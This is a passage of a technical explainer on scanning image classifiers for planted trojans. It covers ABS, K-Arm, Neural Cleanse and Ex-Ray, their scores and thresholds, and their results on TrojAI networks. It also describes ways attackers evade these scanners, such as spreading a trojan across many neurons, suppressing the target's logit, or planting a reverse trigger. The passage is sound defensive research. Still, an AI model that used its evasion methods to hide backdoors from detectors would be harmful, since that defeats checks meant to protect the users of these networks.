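- |m| is the size of the mask. If it exceeds a limit set by the user, the program adds a much heavier penalty.
- SSIM is a standard measure of the similarity of two pictures, from −1 to 1. It matters for the filter version described below.

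The second term is meant to separate compromised neurons from harmless ones. In a clean network, many neurons respond to the same parts of a picture, so a pattern that raises one neuron's activation usually changes the activations of others too. Liu and colleagues call this confounding. They expect it to affect compromised neurons less, because the trigger has to work on any picture.

The measurements in the ABS paper agree with this. In Network-in-Network (NiN) models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the recovered patterns increased the activation of compromised neurons by 102 times its original value on average, against at most 7.6 times for the other candidates. The comparison is partly circular, however, because ABS counts a neuron as compromised only if its pattern works well as a trigger.

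The target label doesn't appear in this formula. The search looks for a trigger that activates one neuron and relies on that neuron to change the label, so if no single neuron can do this, the search has the wrong objective. According to Liu's notes, the version of ABS for the TrojAI competition adds a term that directly increases the target label's logit. This makes it more like Neural Cleanse and less dependent on choosing the right neuron.

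ABS can also search for triggers that are image filters. Liu and colleagues tested two from Instagram: Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and increases the contrast, and Gotham, which turns it into a bluish black and white. A filter changes each picture differently, so no fixed pattern and mask can describe it. ABS instead computes each new pixel as a weighted combination of the original pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it, and the search adjusts the weights. With no mask to keep the change small, the SSIM term limits it by rewarding similarity to the original. The method covers only filters that a single transformation of this kind can approximate.

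### The score and its threshold

ABS evaluates each recovered trigger by its REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger. It uses 30% of the available images to search for the trigger and measures the REASR on the rest.

With one picture per class, the score is coarse. For CIFAR-10, this procedure leaves seven pictures for the test, but the scores for that dataset in the paper's main detection results are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a test on all ten. With either seven or ten pictures, a single picture shifts a network's score by at least 10 percentage points. Testing on more labelled pictures, where they are available, would give a finer score, even if the search itself needs only a few.

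Liu and colleagues propose running the same trigger search on 100 randomly chosen neurons of the same network. ABS declares the network trojaned if a candidate's REASR is an outlier compared with the scores of those neurons. This accounts for how easily any pattern can change that network's predictions. But it requires 100 more searches, and the paper reports only raw scores because, Liu and colleagues say, the final verdicts depend on the settings. Qiu and colleagues tested the released code and found that it contained a fixed threshold of 88%.

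The most important setting is the maximum size of the mask. ABS works regardless of trigger size only if this limit is large enough, although Liu and colleagues describe it as unaffected by trigger size and Gao and colleagues repeat this in their review. On CIFAR-10, with the limit at 6% of the image, as in all the other experiments, triggers covering up to 10% had a REASR of 100%. The score fell to 33% for a trigger covering 14% of the image and 40% for one covering 25%. When the limit was at least as large as the trigger, the score never fell below 85%.

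A cautious user might therefore set the limit to 25%. This could also raise the scores of clean networks, since a larger patch can hide or imitate more of a picture, and Liu and colleagues report no scores for clean networks at limits above 6%. Anyone raising the limit should first scan some networks known to be clean.

The weights in the formula matter less, except for w4. On the trojaned NiN networks, making w2 or w3 a hundred times larger or smaller left the average REASR at 98%, but setting w4 to ten times its default reduced it to 25%.

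### The 2019 tests

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They trained 170 of the trojaned networks themselves, using nine triggers: five coloured patches, two faint perturbations of the whole picture and the two filters. Most of the triggers covered about 6% of the picture. On CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs (GTSRB), they poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data for patches and filters, and 50% for perturbations. The other seven trojaned networks came from earlier papers, including BadNets and the work on neuron hijacking.

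The next table compares the lowest REASR reported for any trigger type with the highest for any clean network. USTS is a set of American traffic signs, and the network also has to locate each sign in a larger scene.

| Dataset and architecture | Lowest trojaned score | Highest clean score | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 90% | 80% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 90% | 80% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 90% | 60% | 20 |
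| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90% | 60% | 20 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 97% | 33% | 20 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 95% | 65% | 20 |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 93% | 53% | 20 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 90% | 20% | 1 |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Age, small network | 100% | 38% | 1 |
| USTS, Fast R-CNN | 77% | 5% | 1 |

The trojaned networks scored higher than the clean ones in every row. The margin was wide on GTSRB and narrow on CIFAR-10, where it was one picture out of ten for two of the architectures. Only two of the 20 clean VGG networks reached 80%, and most were below 65%. Liu and colleagues traced these high scores to strong features of an ordinary class, such as deer antlers.

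No fixed threshold separates all the networks, because the lowest trojaned score, 77%, is below the highest clean score, 80%. The network that scored 77% was a sign detector whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. It would be classified as clean under the released threshold of 88%, although its clean counterpart scored only 5%. A REASR therefore means little without scores from clean networks of the same architecture, trained for the same task. Each of the last four rows has only one clean network, which is too few to show how much clean scores vary.

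The paper's abstract reports a detection rate of over 90% for most cases. The underlying figures are average REASRs, which measure how well the recovered triggers worked, not the share of networks that a scan with a given threshold would flag.

Liu and colleagues also ran ABS without real pictures, using one artificial picture per class, generated from the network as in neuron hijacking. Of 23 trojaned NiN networks, 20 still had a REASR of at least 80%. They caution that they tested only one combination of dataset and architecture.

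The TrojAI competition provided a larger test, in which entrants did not know which networks were trojaned. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that during development, ABS alone found 254 of 276 trojaned networks in a set that also contained 552 clean ones. False alarms were a bigger problem, so the Purdue group added a second stage to remove them. With this stage, ABS reached AUROCs of about 89% to 90% on the competition's hidden test networks in three rounds.

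### Scanning 30 public networks

Liu and colleagues then downloaded 30 networks from the Caffe Model Zoo, an online collection, without knowing whether any contained trojans. Fifteen of the networks sorted faces into eight age groups, and the other 15 sorted them into male and female. ABS used one image per class and limited the trigger to 6% of the picture. They then tested the recovered patterns on 1,000 other images.

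Two networks scored above 85%. In one of the age networks, the pattern led to the answer "25–32" for 88.1% of the images, and in one of the gender networks, another pattern led to "female" for 85.9%.

The gender network's score is weak evidence. Its peers had a median of 71%, and two of them reached 80% and 83%. A network with two classes has only one wrong answer, so a pattern that pushes the output in one direction can succeed easily. If the test images included women, the network would have labelled many of them "female" even without a pattern.

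The age network stands out more clearly, because the median of its peers was 26% and the next highest score was 57%. It was also slightly less accurate than the others, at 71.2% against an average of 75.3%. Liu and colleagues call it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty".

The scan shows that someone could fool this network with a small patch, which is a reason not to use the network for anything important, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness. Clean networks had reached 80% in the controlled tests, and the highest of 30 scores is likely to look unusual anyway. Finding out whether the weakness was planted would require the training data or information from the people who trained the network.

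### Does one neuron carry the trojan?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ABS works only if stimulating a single neuron can raise the network's output for the target label. In the 2019 tests, which included trojaned networks from earlier papers, ABS found an average of two to eight compromised neurons per trojaned network, depending on the dataset and architecture, and any one of them was enough to recover a working trigger. Some attacks even target a single neuron. SecurityWeek describes one from George Mason University that flips one bit in memory, changing one of the network's weights, and uses a trigger designed to activate one neuron strongly. A scan of the stored network would still miss this trojan, because the attacker creates it only after the network is loaded into memory.

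Critics doubt that ordinary poisoning reliably produces such neurons. Qiu and colleagues poisoned 50%, 11% or 1.5% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using two architectures and a small patch as the trigger. The attack success rate was above 99% at every level. ABS detected the trojans only at 50%, far more than the few percent an attacker would normally poison. At the two lower levels, the REASR was almost the same as for clean networks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the trojan in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many.

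These results conflict with the 2019 tests, which included networks with 1% and 9% poisoning. Liu and colleagues reported one score for each group of three networks, and Qiu and colleagues could match those scores only by assuming that each was the best of its group. However, the ABS paper also plots the scores of all the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks, and the trojaned and clean groups are well separated.

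The released code may explain part of the disagreement. Liu warns in the notes that it works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some architectures, so the failures on GTSRB may come from the program rather than the method. The failures on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain this way. Either way, a user of the released code cannot count on getting the published scores.

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues deliberately spread the trojan. They trained a clean network, then continued training on data that was 50% poisoned while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. No neuron could change much, yet the attack success rate was at least 99.78%. On CIFAR-10, the REASR was 56.0% with the trojan and 57.7% without it for the VGG network, and 21.8% and 21.2% for the ResNet. ABS had otherwise succeeded at this poisoning rate, so the small weight changes probably caused it to fail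 here.

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, challenged the assumption with a CIFAR-10 network that gave the target label only if a picture contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. The combined trigger worked on 99.9% of pictures, and ABS failed to detect the trojan. They attribute the failure to the trojan needing several neurons to be active together. That is plausible but not certain, because a single neuron in a later layer could respond to the combination, and they don't say which step of ABS failed. Liu and colleagues had also excluded combinations of triggers from the attacks they meant to detect.

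Liu and colleagues respond to the general objection by saying that ABS can stimulate several neurons at once. They tried this on 15 trojaned NiN networks, replacing f1 in the formula with the summed activations of all the compromised neurons that ABS had found. The recovered triggers looked no better than those from one neuron, and both kinds had a very high REASR. They take this as support for using one neuron. But a single neuron was enough in all these networks, so the experiment did not test trojans that need several.

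The main difficulty with those trojans is finding the right group of neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains nearly 50 million pairs, and far more groups of three. Liu and colleagues leave open how to identify interacting neurons without trying every combination. They did find that ABS still detected networks trained to evade it when it examined 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. Examining more candidates helps if the trojan leaves at least one neuron with some effect of its own.

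A direct test would need networks in which the number of compromised neurons is known. *BDefects4NN* (2024) provides 1,654 trojaned networks, built with four attacks on four architectures, and labels their infected neurons. It is meant for testing methods that locate these neurons, but one could also use it to measure how the REASR falls as a trojan spreads across more neurons.

### One trigger per label, and triggers for one class

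ABS also assumes that each target label has a single trigger, because a uniform trigger in the poisoned data should make one feature, and so one neuron, dominant. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) lists this and the one-neuron assumption as main limitations. Gao and colleagues say that ABS could not handle several triggers for the same label, and Reese and colleagues say that this case is difficult for trigger inversion in general.

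It is less clear that ABS would fail. If two unrelated triggers led to the same label, the network might develop a compromised neuron for each, and ABS would need to find only one to flag the network. ABS is more likely to fail if the triggers share neurons, so that no single neuron has a strong effect alone. Veldanda and Garg built a network suitable for testing this, a face-recognition model in which lipstick, sunglasses or coloured eyebrows each produced the same label. They could not run ABS on it because the version they had worked only on CIFAR-10 and one architecture.

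A third assumption, that the trigger works on images of every class, fails for label-specific trojans. Taking the minimum lift across all images can then give the compromised neuron a low score, since stimulating it may have little effect on images outside the victim class. Liu and colleagues tested one such case, a CIFAR-10 ResNet with ten triggers, each of which made the network misclassify images of one class as the next. They gave ABS five extra images per class, because a recovered trigger can only be tested on images of the victim class.

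ABS recovered nine of the ten triggers with a REASR of 100%, but the trigger that turned horses into ships scored 17%. A clean network also reached 100% for the label "deer", so ABS would have wrongly flagged it as trojaned. Flipping a single class is easier than flipping all of them, and an ordinary feature of the target class is more often enough to do it.

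## K-Arm: sharing the search among many classes

A scan for both universal and label-specific trojans in a network with N classes needs N + N(N − 1) = N² searches. That is 529 searches for 23 classes and 1,000,000 for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class network from the second round of the TrojAI competition in 15 hours. The competition allowed about ten minutes per network, which is just over a second per search. K-Arm keeps many searches open at once, runs each for a short time, and gives most of the remaining time to those making progress.

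### Why dropping labels early fails

To save time on networks with many classes, Neural Cleanse can run a short search and continue only with the labels whose masks are smallest. Shen and colleagues tried this shortcut on a TrojAI network with 14 labels and a universal trojan. The time limit allowed them to continue with only five labels. After ten steps, the trigger for the true target label was still larger than most of the others, so the shortcut dropped that label and the scan could no longer find the trojan.

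ABS can fail in the same way. In one trojaned network from the competition's first round, the neuron that carried the trojan ranked 134th, far outside the top ten that ABS searches.

A trigger's size early in the search does not reliably predict its final size. In another TrojAI network, the target's trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation and only later became the smallest. Shen and colleagues observe that the search for a clean label may quickly find a fairly small trigger but then gets stuck, whereas the trigger for a target label keeps shrinking. This fits the geometry behind Neural Cleanse, in which a planted trojan creates a shortcut to the target. K-Arm therefore uses both a trigger's size and how that size changes over time.

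### The multi-armed bandit

K-Arm is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in the study of decisions under uncertainty. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different unknown payouts. The gambler must decide whether to spend each coin on the machine that has paid best so far or on finding out whether another pays better. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023), which applies the idea to choosing inputs for automated software tests, describes this as a trade-off between exploiting the best-looking machine and exploring the rest.

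In K-Arm, each machine, or arm, is the search for one target label or for one pair of victim and target. Playing an arm means running its search a little further, and a smaller trigger counts as a better payout. The analogy is loose because a machine in the textbook problem pays out at the same average rate however often it is played, while a trigger gets harder to shrink as it gets smaller. The gambler also wants the largest total winnings, whereas the defender only needs to find one arm with a very small trigger. The mathematical guarantees for the textbook problem therefore don't automatically apply to K-Arm, and Shen and colleagues supply their own analysis.

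### One round of optimisation

Each arm runs much the same search as Neural Cleanse. Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, counts K-Arm among the many scanners built on Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern. An arm for a universal trojan uses clean pictures from all the other classes, while an arm for a label-specific trojan uses only those from the victim class.

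K-Arm divides this search into rounds. A round ends successfully when the program finds a trigger that sends more than 99% of the pictures to the target label and has a smaller mask than the arm's previous trigger. If the program reaches ten epochs or runs out of pictures without finding one, the round fails and the arm keeps its old trigger. Even a tiny reduction counts as a success, so the amount the mask shrinks is more informative than the number of successful rounds.

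The scan first runs every arm for two rounds as a warm-up. The program then repeatedly chooses one arm and runs it for one round, until it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time.

### Choosing the next arm

To choose an arm, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above ε, which Shen and colleagues set to 0.3, it takes the arm with the highest score. Otherwise it picks an arm at random. This rule, called ε-greedy, gives about 70% of the rounds to the highest-scoring arm and spreads the other 30% evenly over all the arms.

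The score depends on the size of the arm's first working trigger, |m_1|, the size of its current trigger, |m|, and the total time T the program has spent on the arm. Shen and colleagues print it as

(|m| − |m_1|)/T + β/|m|

with β set to 100,000. The second term favours arms with small triggers. The first term is meant to favour arms whose triggers shrink fast, but the printed version penalises them. If a trigger shrinks from 2,000 to 1,250 in 20 seconds, the first term is −37.5, and faster shrinkage would make it lower still.

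This is almost certainly a misprint, and the intended score is

(|m_1| − |m|)/T + β/|m|

The paper's text describes a label as promising if its trigger has kept shrinking, as does the K-Arm team's own account in Reese and colleagues' report. The tests of β also support this reading. Accuracy and running time stayed fairly stable when β varied from 100 to 1,000,000. With β at 100, the second term is only 0.1 for a trigger of size 1,000, so the first term would decide most choices. With the printed sign, the program would then keep choosing the arms whose triggers shrank most slowly, and would reach the target mainly through random draws. The notes to the released code, PurduePAML's *K-Arm Backdoor Optimization*, list β as a parameter but do not give the formula, so anyone who builds on the code should check the line that computes the score.

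The rate of shrinkage matters more at the start, when triggers are large and β/|m| is therefore small. Later, every trigger shrinks more slowly, and the size of the current trigger matters more. Because T is measured in time, a faster computer gives more weight to the rate of shrinkage. However, the tests of β suggest that the exact balance is not critical.

### A short example

Suppose a network has three arms, A, B and C, and C is the attacker's target. Every round takes ten seconds, and the program has spent 20 seconds on each arm by the end of the warm-up. The first working triggers had sizes of 2,000 for A, 1,600 for B and 3,600 for C. For simplicity, no random draw changes the choice of arm.

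| Stage | Size A | Size B | Size C | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 117.5 | 71.7 | 101.7 |
| Round 1: A | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 105.0 | 71.7 | 101.7 |
| Round 2: A | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 98.8 | 71.7 | 101.7 |
| Round 3: C | 1,250 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 98.8 | 71.7 | 163.3 |
| Round 4: C | 1,250 | 1,500 | 500 | 98.8 | 71.7 | 277.5 |
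| Round 5: C | 1,250 | 1,500 | 280 | 98.8 | 71.7 | 423.5 |

After the warm-up, C has the largest trigger, so a scanner that kept only the two smallest would drop it. K-Arm first chooses A, which has the highest score, (2,000 − 1,250)/20 + 100,000/1,250 = 117.5. Each failed round on A adds to the time spent without shrinking its trigger, so its score falls. After two failures, C has the highest score, and its trigger then shrinks quickly. When the trigger reaches 280, below the limit of 300 that Shen and colleagues use for TrojAI networks, K-Arm stops and reports a trojan.

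With the printed formula, B would have the highest score after the warm-up, at 61.7, and C the lowest, at −18.3. If B then got stuck, its score would rise with every failed round, because the time spent on it would bring its negative first term closer to zero.

The example also shows why the program needs random draws. However long A is stuck, its score cannot fall below 100,000/1,250 = 80. If A had got stuck at a size of 900, this minimum would be 111, above C's score of 101.7, and the program would never choose C on score alone. With three arms, a random draw gives C a one in ten chance in each round, and one successful round would soon put it ahead. With 1,000 arms the chance is only about one in 3,300, so random draws help little unless there are few arms.

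### The size threshold

K-Arm decides whether a network is trojaned by comparing the size of the smallest trigger it has found with a fixed threshold, which is 300 for TrojAI networks and 350 for ImageNet. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes this test the same way and calls K-Arm a state-of-the-art detector. The released code has separate bounds for different types of trojan.

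Unlike Neural Cleanse's outlier test, a fixed threshold can flag a network with only two classes and does not require most labels to be untouched. But the right threshold depends on the size of the pictures. TrojAI pictures measure 224 × 224 pixels, so a mask with one value per pixel and a norm of 300 covers the equivalent of 0.6% of the picture. Shen and colleagues describe a mask with the same dimensions as the picture, including its colour channels. By that count, a solid square of 10 × 10 pixels has a norm of 300.

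The same threshold would not work for small pictures. In the sample scan that Wang and colleagues distribute with Neural Cleanse, the median norm for the 43 traffic signs was 64.5, so a threshold of 300 would flag that network whether or not it had a trojan. The median would still be below 300 if it were tripled to allow for the colour channels.

Shen and colleagues tried thresholds from 100 to 500 on 40 networks from TrojAI's second round, half of them trojaned. Low thresholds missed many real triggers, but accuracy was stable at about 91% between 300 and 500. A defender with different images or a different task needs to repeat this calibration on networks already known to be clean or trojaned. PurduePAML also warns that some parameters may need tuning for other types of network.

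Because of the stopping rule, a trojan verdict is easier to check than a clean one. The program reports a trojan along with a trigger that anyone can test on more pictures, whereas a clean verdict means only that it found no trigger below the threshold in the time it had.

### What the theory assumes and proves

Shen and colleagues also analyse how long K-Arm should take to find the trigger for the true target. They assume that every round takes the same time and that the target needs R rounds in total, two of them during the warm-up. When the program chooses by score, it picks the target with a fixed probability p. With K arms, the chance that a given round after the warm-up goes to the target is then

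q = (1 − ε)p + ε/K

On average, the program needs 1/q rounds for each one that goes to the target, so the expected length of the scan is

2K + (R − 2)/q rounds

The first part is the warm-up. The second is the average wait until the target has had its remaining R − 2 rounds.

For the first TrojAI round, Shen and colleagues give K = 5 and R = 50. If p were 0.8, q would be 0.62, and the scan would take about 87 rounds, including ten for the warm-up. Neural Cleanse searches the labels one at a time, so it would need an average of (K + 1)R/2 = 150 rounds to finish the target. This estimate favors Neural Cleanse, since its outlier test needs all the labels, which would take 250 rounds.

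With 1,000 arms and the same R and p, K-Arm would take about 2,086 rounds, 2,000 of them in the warm-up, while Neural Cleanse would take 25,025 to finish the target's search. K-Arm saves rounds with few arms by not finishing the searches for clean labels, and with many arms by running only the two warm-up rounds for most of those labels.

The proof that K-Arm is faster on average than Neural Cleanse requires q to be above 2/K and R to be more than twice K. The second condition does not hold for ImageNet, where R is far below K, but the proof still works if the first condition is slightly stricter. With K = 1,000 and R = 50, q must be above 0.0021 instead of 0.0020.

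The more important assumption is that p is fixed. The analysis shows how much time K-Arm saves if the score picks out the target often enough, but not that the score will do so. When the target starts behind, as in the cases that motivated K-Arm, p can be close to zero for many rounds. The comparison with Neural Cleanse's shortcut also assumes that the score picks out the target often enough. When the shortcut keeps three labels, including the target, K-Arm is faster on average only if more than half of its rounds after the warm-up go to the target.

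Shen and colleagues also infer that a shorter expected time makes K-Arm more likely to finish within a given limit, but this does not always follow. With a limit of 2,000 rounds for 1,000 labels, K-Arm could not get past the warm-up, while Neural Cleanse would complete 40 labels and have a 4% chance of reaching the target. The analysis does not cover false alarms, because it considers only networks that have a trojan.

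### Pre-screening the arms

Since the warm-up takes most of the computation when there are many arms, K-Arm can first discard arms that look unpromising. It runs the network on the clean pictures and ranks the labels for each picture by their logits. It keeps an arm for a universal trojan if the target label is in the top 25% for at least 65% of the pictures. It keeps an arm with a victim and a target if the target is in the top 25% for at least 90% of the pictures of the victim class. This takes very little computation because it involves no optimisation.

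Poisoning explains why such a test may work. A poisoned picture shows both a stop sign and the trigger, and the attacker has labelled it as a speed-limit sign. During training, the network learns a strong link between the trigger and that label, but also a weak link between the ordinary features of stop signs and that label. The weak link raises the logit for "speed limit" on clean stop signs, though not enough to change the network's answer. A universal trojan raises the target label's logit in this way for pictures of many classes.

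This account does not obviously apply to attacks that leave all the labels correct. But when Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on ImageNet networks with such a trojan, pre-screening did not reduce the share of networks that K-Arm classified correctly. Either these attacks leave a similar trace for another reason, or the target happened to rank highly for the victim's pictures. Shen and colleagues also used the ranking alone to detect trojans whose trigger changes from picture to picture.

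The rule can keep at most about 38% of the arms. Only a quarter of the labels can be in the top quarter for any one picture, so at most 25/65 of the labels can reach the required 65%. In practice it kept far fewer. For universal trojans on ImageNet, about 20 of 1,000 arms were left, which cuts the warm-up from 2,000 rounds to 40. The random draws also become useful again, because each arm's chance of being drawn at random in a given round rises to about one in 67.

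But pre-screening also discards pairs early, and it can fail in the same way as the early choice K-Arm was meant to replace. In one network from TrojAI's fourth round, it kept 13 of 342 pairs but dropped the true one, because the target label was in the top quarter for only 60% of the victim's pictures, short of the required 90%. The scan then found no trigger below the threshold and reported the network as clean. Shen and colleagues found that a stricter rank cut-off loses more true targets, while a looser one makes the scan slower. A defender who has time could scan again with looser settings, or without pre-screening, before accepting a clean verdict.

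An attacker who knows the rule can also train the network to keep the target's logit low on clean pictures. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 networks, giving the added penalty different weights in training:

| Weight of penalty | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate | True target survived pre-screening | K-Arm detected the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
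| 1 | 78.1% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 92.9% | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 92.6% | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 35.4% | 0.0% | – | – |

A penalty strong enough to hide some of the trojans lowers accuracy by more than eight percentage points, which a customer who tests the network might well notice. But this is the first attack that the scanner's designers tried, and they tested it on few networks. A more careful attack might reduce accuracy less. The designers did not find a way to attack the scheduler itself.

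The Purdue group later applied a similar approach to networks that locate objects in a scene. These require even more searches because the trigger can affect any of many candidate boxes. Reese and colleagues report that scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per network on this task, for which the competition allowed ten minutes. The Purdue group's scanner, ODSCAN, picks out a few likely pairs of victim and target classes, then optimises a trigger for all the boxes at once for a few steps. It then repeatedly selects the boxes in which the target label has gained the most confidence and concentrates on those. It finishes in a few hundred seconds.

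### How often the true target comes first

To test whether the scheduler identifies the target label, Shen and colleagues took 100 trojaned networks from each of the first four TrojAI rounds and tracked the size of the target label's trigger during the scan. The target label had the smallest trigger in 60% to 70% of the networks after the warm-up and in about 90% by the end of the scan.

A longer warm-up would not be a good substitute for the scheduler. The four sets of networks needed different numbers of rounds to reach 90%, so no single length suits them all. A warm-up of 20 rounds would also require hundreds of epochs of optimisation for every arm.

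In the remaining tenth, about 40 of the 400 networks, some other label had the smallest trigger at the end. More time would probably not have helped much, because the curves had levelled off. Some of these networks may still get the right verdict, since K-Arm flags a network if any label has a small enough trigger. But the scan would then identify the wrong target, and a defender who used the recovered trigger to repair the network might leave the attacker's trigger working. If no label's trigger falls below the threshold, the scan misses the trojan. This can happen when pre-screening drops the true pair, or when the victim and target classes look so alike that the symmetry test, which is meant to rule out natural features, directs the search away from them.

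## Telling planted triggers from natural features

A search for a small trigger can succeed in a network that nobody has tampered with. A classifier learns whatever separates its classes, and a strong feature of one class can outweigh everything else in a picture. *EX-RAY* gives the extreme example of pasting a picture of one class over 80% of another picture, which will very likely make the network answer with the pasted class. Nobody would call that a trojan, but a natural feature is harder to tell from a planted trigger when a much smaller piece of the target class is enough to change the answer.

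### Working patterns in clean networks

Some of ABS's high scores on clean CIFAR-10 networks come from natural features, such as an antler-like pattern for "deer". In a clean ImageNet network, a patch of 25 × 25 pixels that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, made the network label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. Some natural triggers work on pictures of every class. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made an ordinary network from the official PyTorch website assign one label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

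TrojAI networks are especially prone to this. They classify artificial traffic signs, each a coloured polygon with a symbol in the middle, and some signs differ only in the symbol. In a clean fourth-round network, Shen and colleagues recovered a small pattern that turned one sign into a similar one and resembled the second sign's symbol. *EX-RAY* describes the same thing in a clean second-round network with two kinds of blue octagon. Neural Cleanse and ABS reported both networks as trojaned.

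Trigger size alone cannot distinguish planted triggers from natural features in such cases. The planted patches in the second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS could use patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. With a limit of 900 pixels, it still flagged 218. Having few clean pictures makes false alarms more likely, because it is easy to find a pattern that only has to change the network's label for two to five pictures per class.

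Natural features can also hide a real trojan. In the ABS paper, Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle in a CIFAR-10 network, with "airplane" as the target label, and ran Neural Cleanse on that label repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. In 60% of runs it recovered something close to the rectangle. In the other 40% it found a wing-like pattern, which may be no smaller than the patterns for other labels.

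If the runs are independent, three of them have a 94% chance of finding the rectangle at least once (1 − 0.4³). A defender can therefore repeat the search and keep the smallest mask. She should repeat it for every class, since extra runs for one suspect would make its mask look unusually small. Repetition takes more time, and a longer search also finds smaller natural triggers. Shen and colleagues give this as one reason Neural Cleanse, which searches every label to the end, raises so many false alarms.

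### Searching in the opposite direction

K-Arm's remedy relies on natural similarity being symmetric. If two signs differ only in a small symbol, small patterns should be able to turn each sign into the other. A planted label-specific trigger works in only one direction.

For each pair of victim v and target t, K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and compares the results:

R(v → t) = S(v → t) / S(t → v)

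Here S is K-Arm's ordinary score for an arm, which is higher for triggers that are small and shrinking fast. A ratio near 1 suggests that the two classes are similar, and a high ratio suggests a trojan. The invented example below shows two pairs partway through a scan, after 40 seconds on each direction. It uses the score with its misprinted sign corrected.

| Pair | Direction | First size | Current size | Score | Ratio |
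|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trojan | victim to target | 2,000 | 400 | 290 | 3.5 |
| | target to victim | 2,400 | 1,600 | 82.5 | |
| Similar signs | first to second | 1,600 | 400 | 280 | 1.2 |
| | second to first | 1,700 | 500 | 230 | |

The ordinary scores, 290 and 280, hardly distinguish the two pairs, but the ratios do. K-Arm uses the ratio to choose which pair to work on next. Shen and colleagues give no cut-off for the ratio, and the verdict still depends on whether a trigger falls below the size threshold. The test works mainly by spending less time on natural pairs, which leaves their triggers large.

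Shen and colleagues ran K-Arm with and without the test, using pre-screening in both cases. The test raised accuracy from 75% to 89% on second-round TrojAI networks, from 79% to 91% on third-round networks and from 80% to 89% on fourth-round networks. Scans took about twice as long with it. The results do not show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms and how much from finding more trojans.

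The test has several weaknesses:

- It covers only label-specific triggers. Shen and colleagues say that natural features rarely cause confusion in the search for universal ones, but Tao and colleagues' ImageNet patch shows that they can.
- If the attacker chooses a victim and a target that already look alike, the reverse direction is easy too, and the trojan looks natural.
- An attacker could presumably plant a second trojan in the opposite direction to bring the ratio back towards 1.
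- Natural features can be one-sided. Adding antlers may turn a horse into a deer, while the reverse may require hiding them.

Trigger sizes published in *EX-RAY* illustrate the last problem. In one trojaned CIFAR-10 network, the pair of classes involved in the trojan needed a trigger of size 21 in the attacker's direction and 48 in the other. An uninvolved pair needed 23 and 54. With triggers this small, K-Arm's score depends almost entirely on size, so both pairs would have a ratio of about 2.3 between the two directions.

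### Comparing features inside the network

The Purdue group added a second stage, Ex-Ray, to ABS. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*. It is based on the idea that a planted trigger changes the network's answer through features that do not belong to the target class. Ex-Ray takes a trigger recovered by another scanner and checks whether it excites the features that normally separate the victim class from the target class.

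Ex-Ray works in a late layer of the network, whose output consists of many feature maps, each showing where in the picture a learned feature appears. It first compares clean pictures of the victim and target classes. It searches for the smallest set of feature maps that, when swapped between a victim picture and a target picture, also swaps the network's classifications. This produces a list, M1, that gives each feature map a number from 0 (no exchange) to 1 (full exchange), with 0.5 meaning an even mixture. Ex-Ray then repeats the procedure on victim pictures with and without the recovered trigger to produce a second list, M2.

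The trigger counts as natural if the lists overlap enough:

sum(min(M1, M2)) > 0.8 × min(sum(M1), sum(M2))

Suppose a layer has five feature maps and M1 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M2 is (0, 0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8), the overlap is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The smaller sum is 1.9, so the overlap must exceed 1.52 for the trigger to count as natural, and it does. If M2 is instead (1, 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0), the overlap is only 0.2, and Ex-Ray reports a planted trigger.

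The swap has to work in both directions because a natural pattern can also change the network's prediction by covering up the victim class's features. A search that only copied target-class features into victim-class images would miss this and misclassify the pattern as planted.

The search for M1 and M2 is partly random and uses few pictures, so two equivalent lists may not overlap. Ex-Ray therefore also tries each list in the other's place. If the swaps still change the answers more than 80% of the time, it treats the trigger as natural. On the patch triggers of the second round, this check cut false alarms from 33 to 19 but also made Ex-Ray miss eight real trojans that it would otherwise have caught. Ex-Ray labels a network clean only if all the triggers recovered from it count as natural.

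The next table gives the results with ABS as the first stage. Patches are fixed patterns, and filters change the whole picture.

| Networks | Trojans found by ABS | With Ex-Ray | Clean networks flagged by ABS | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
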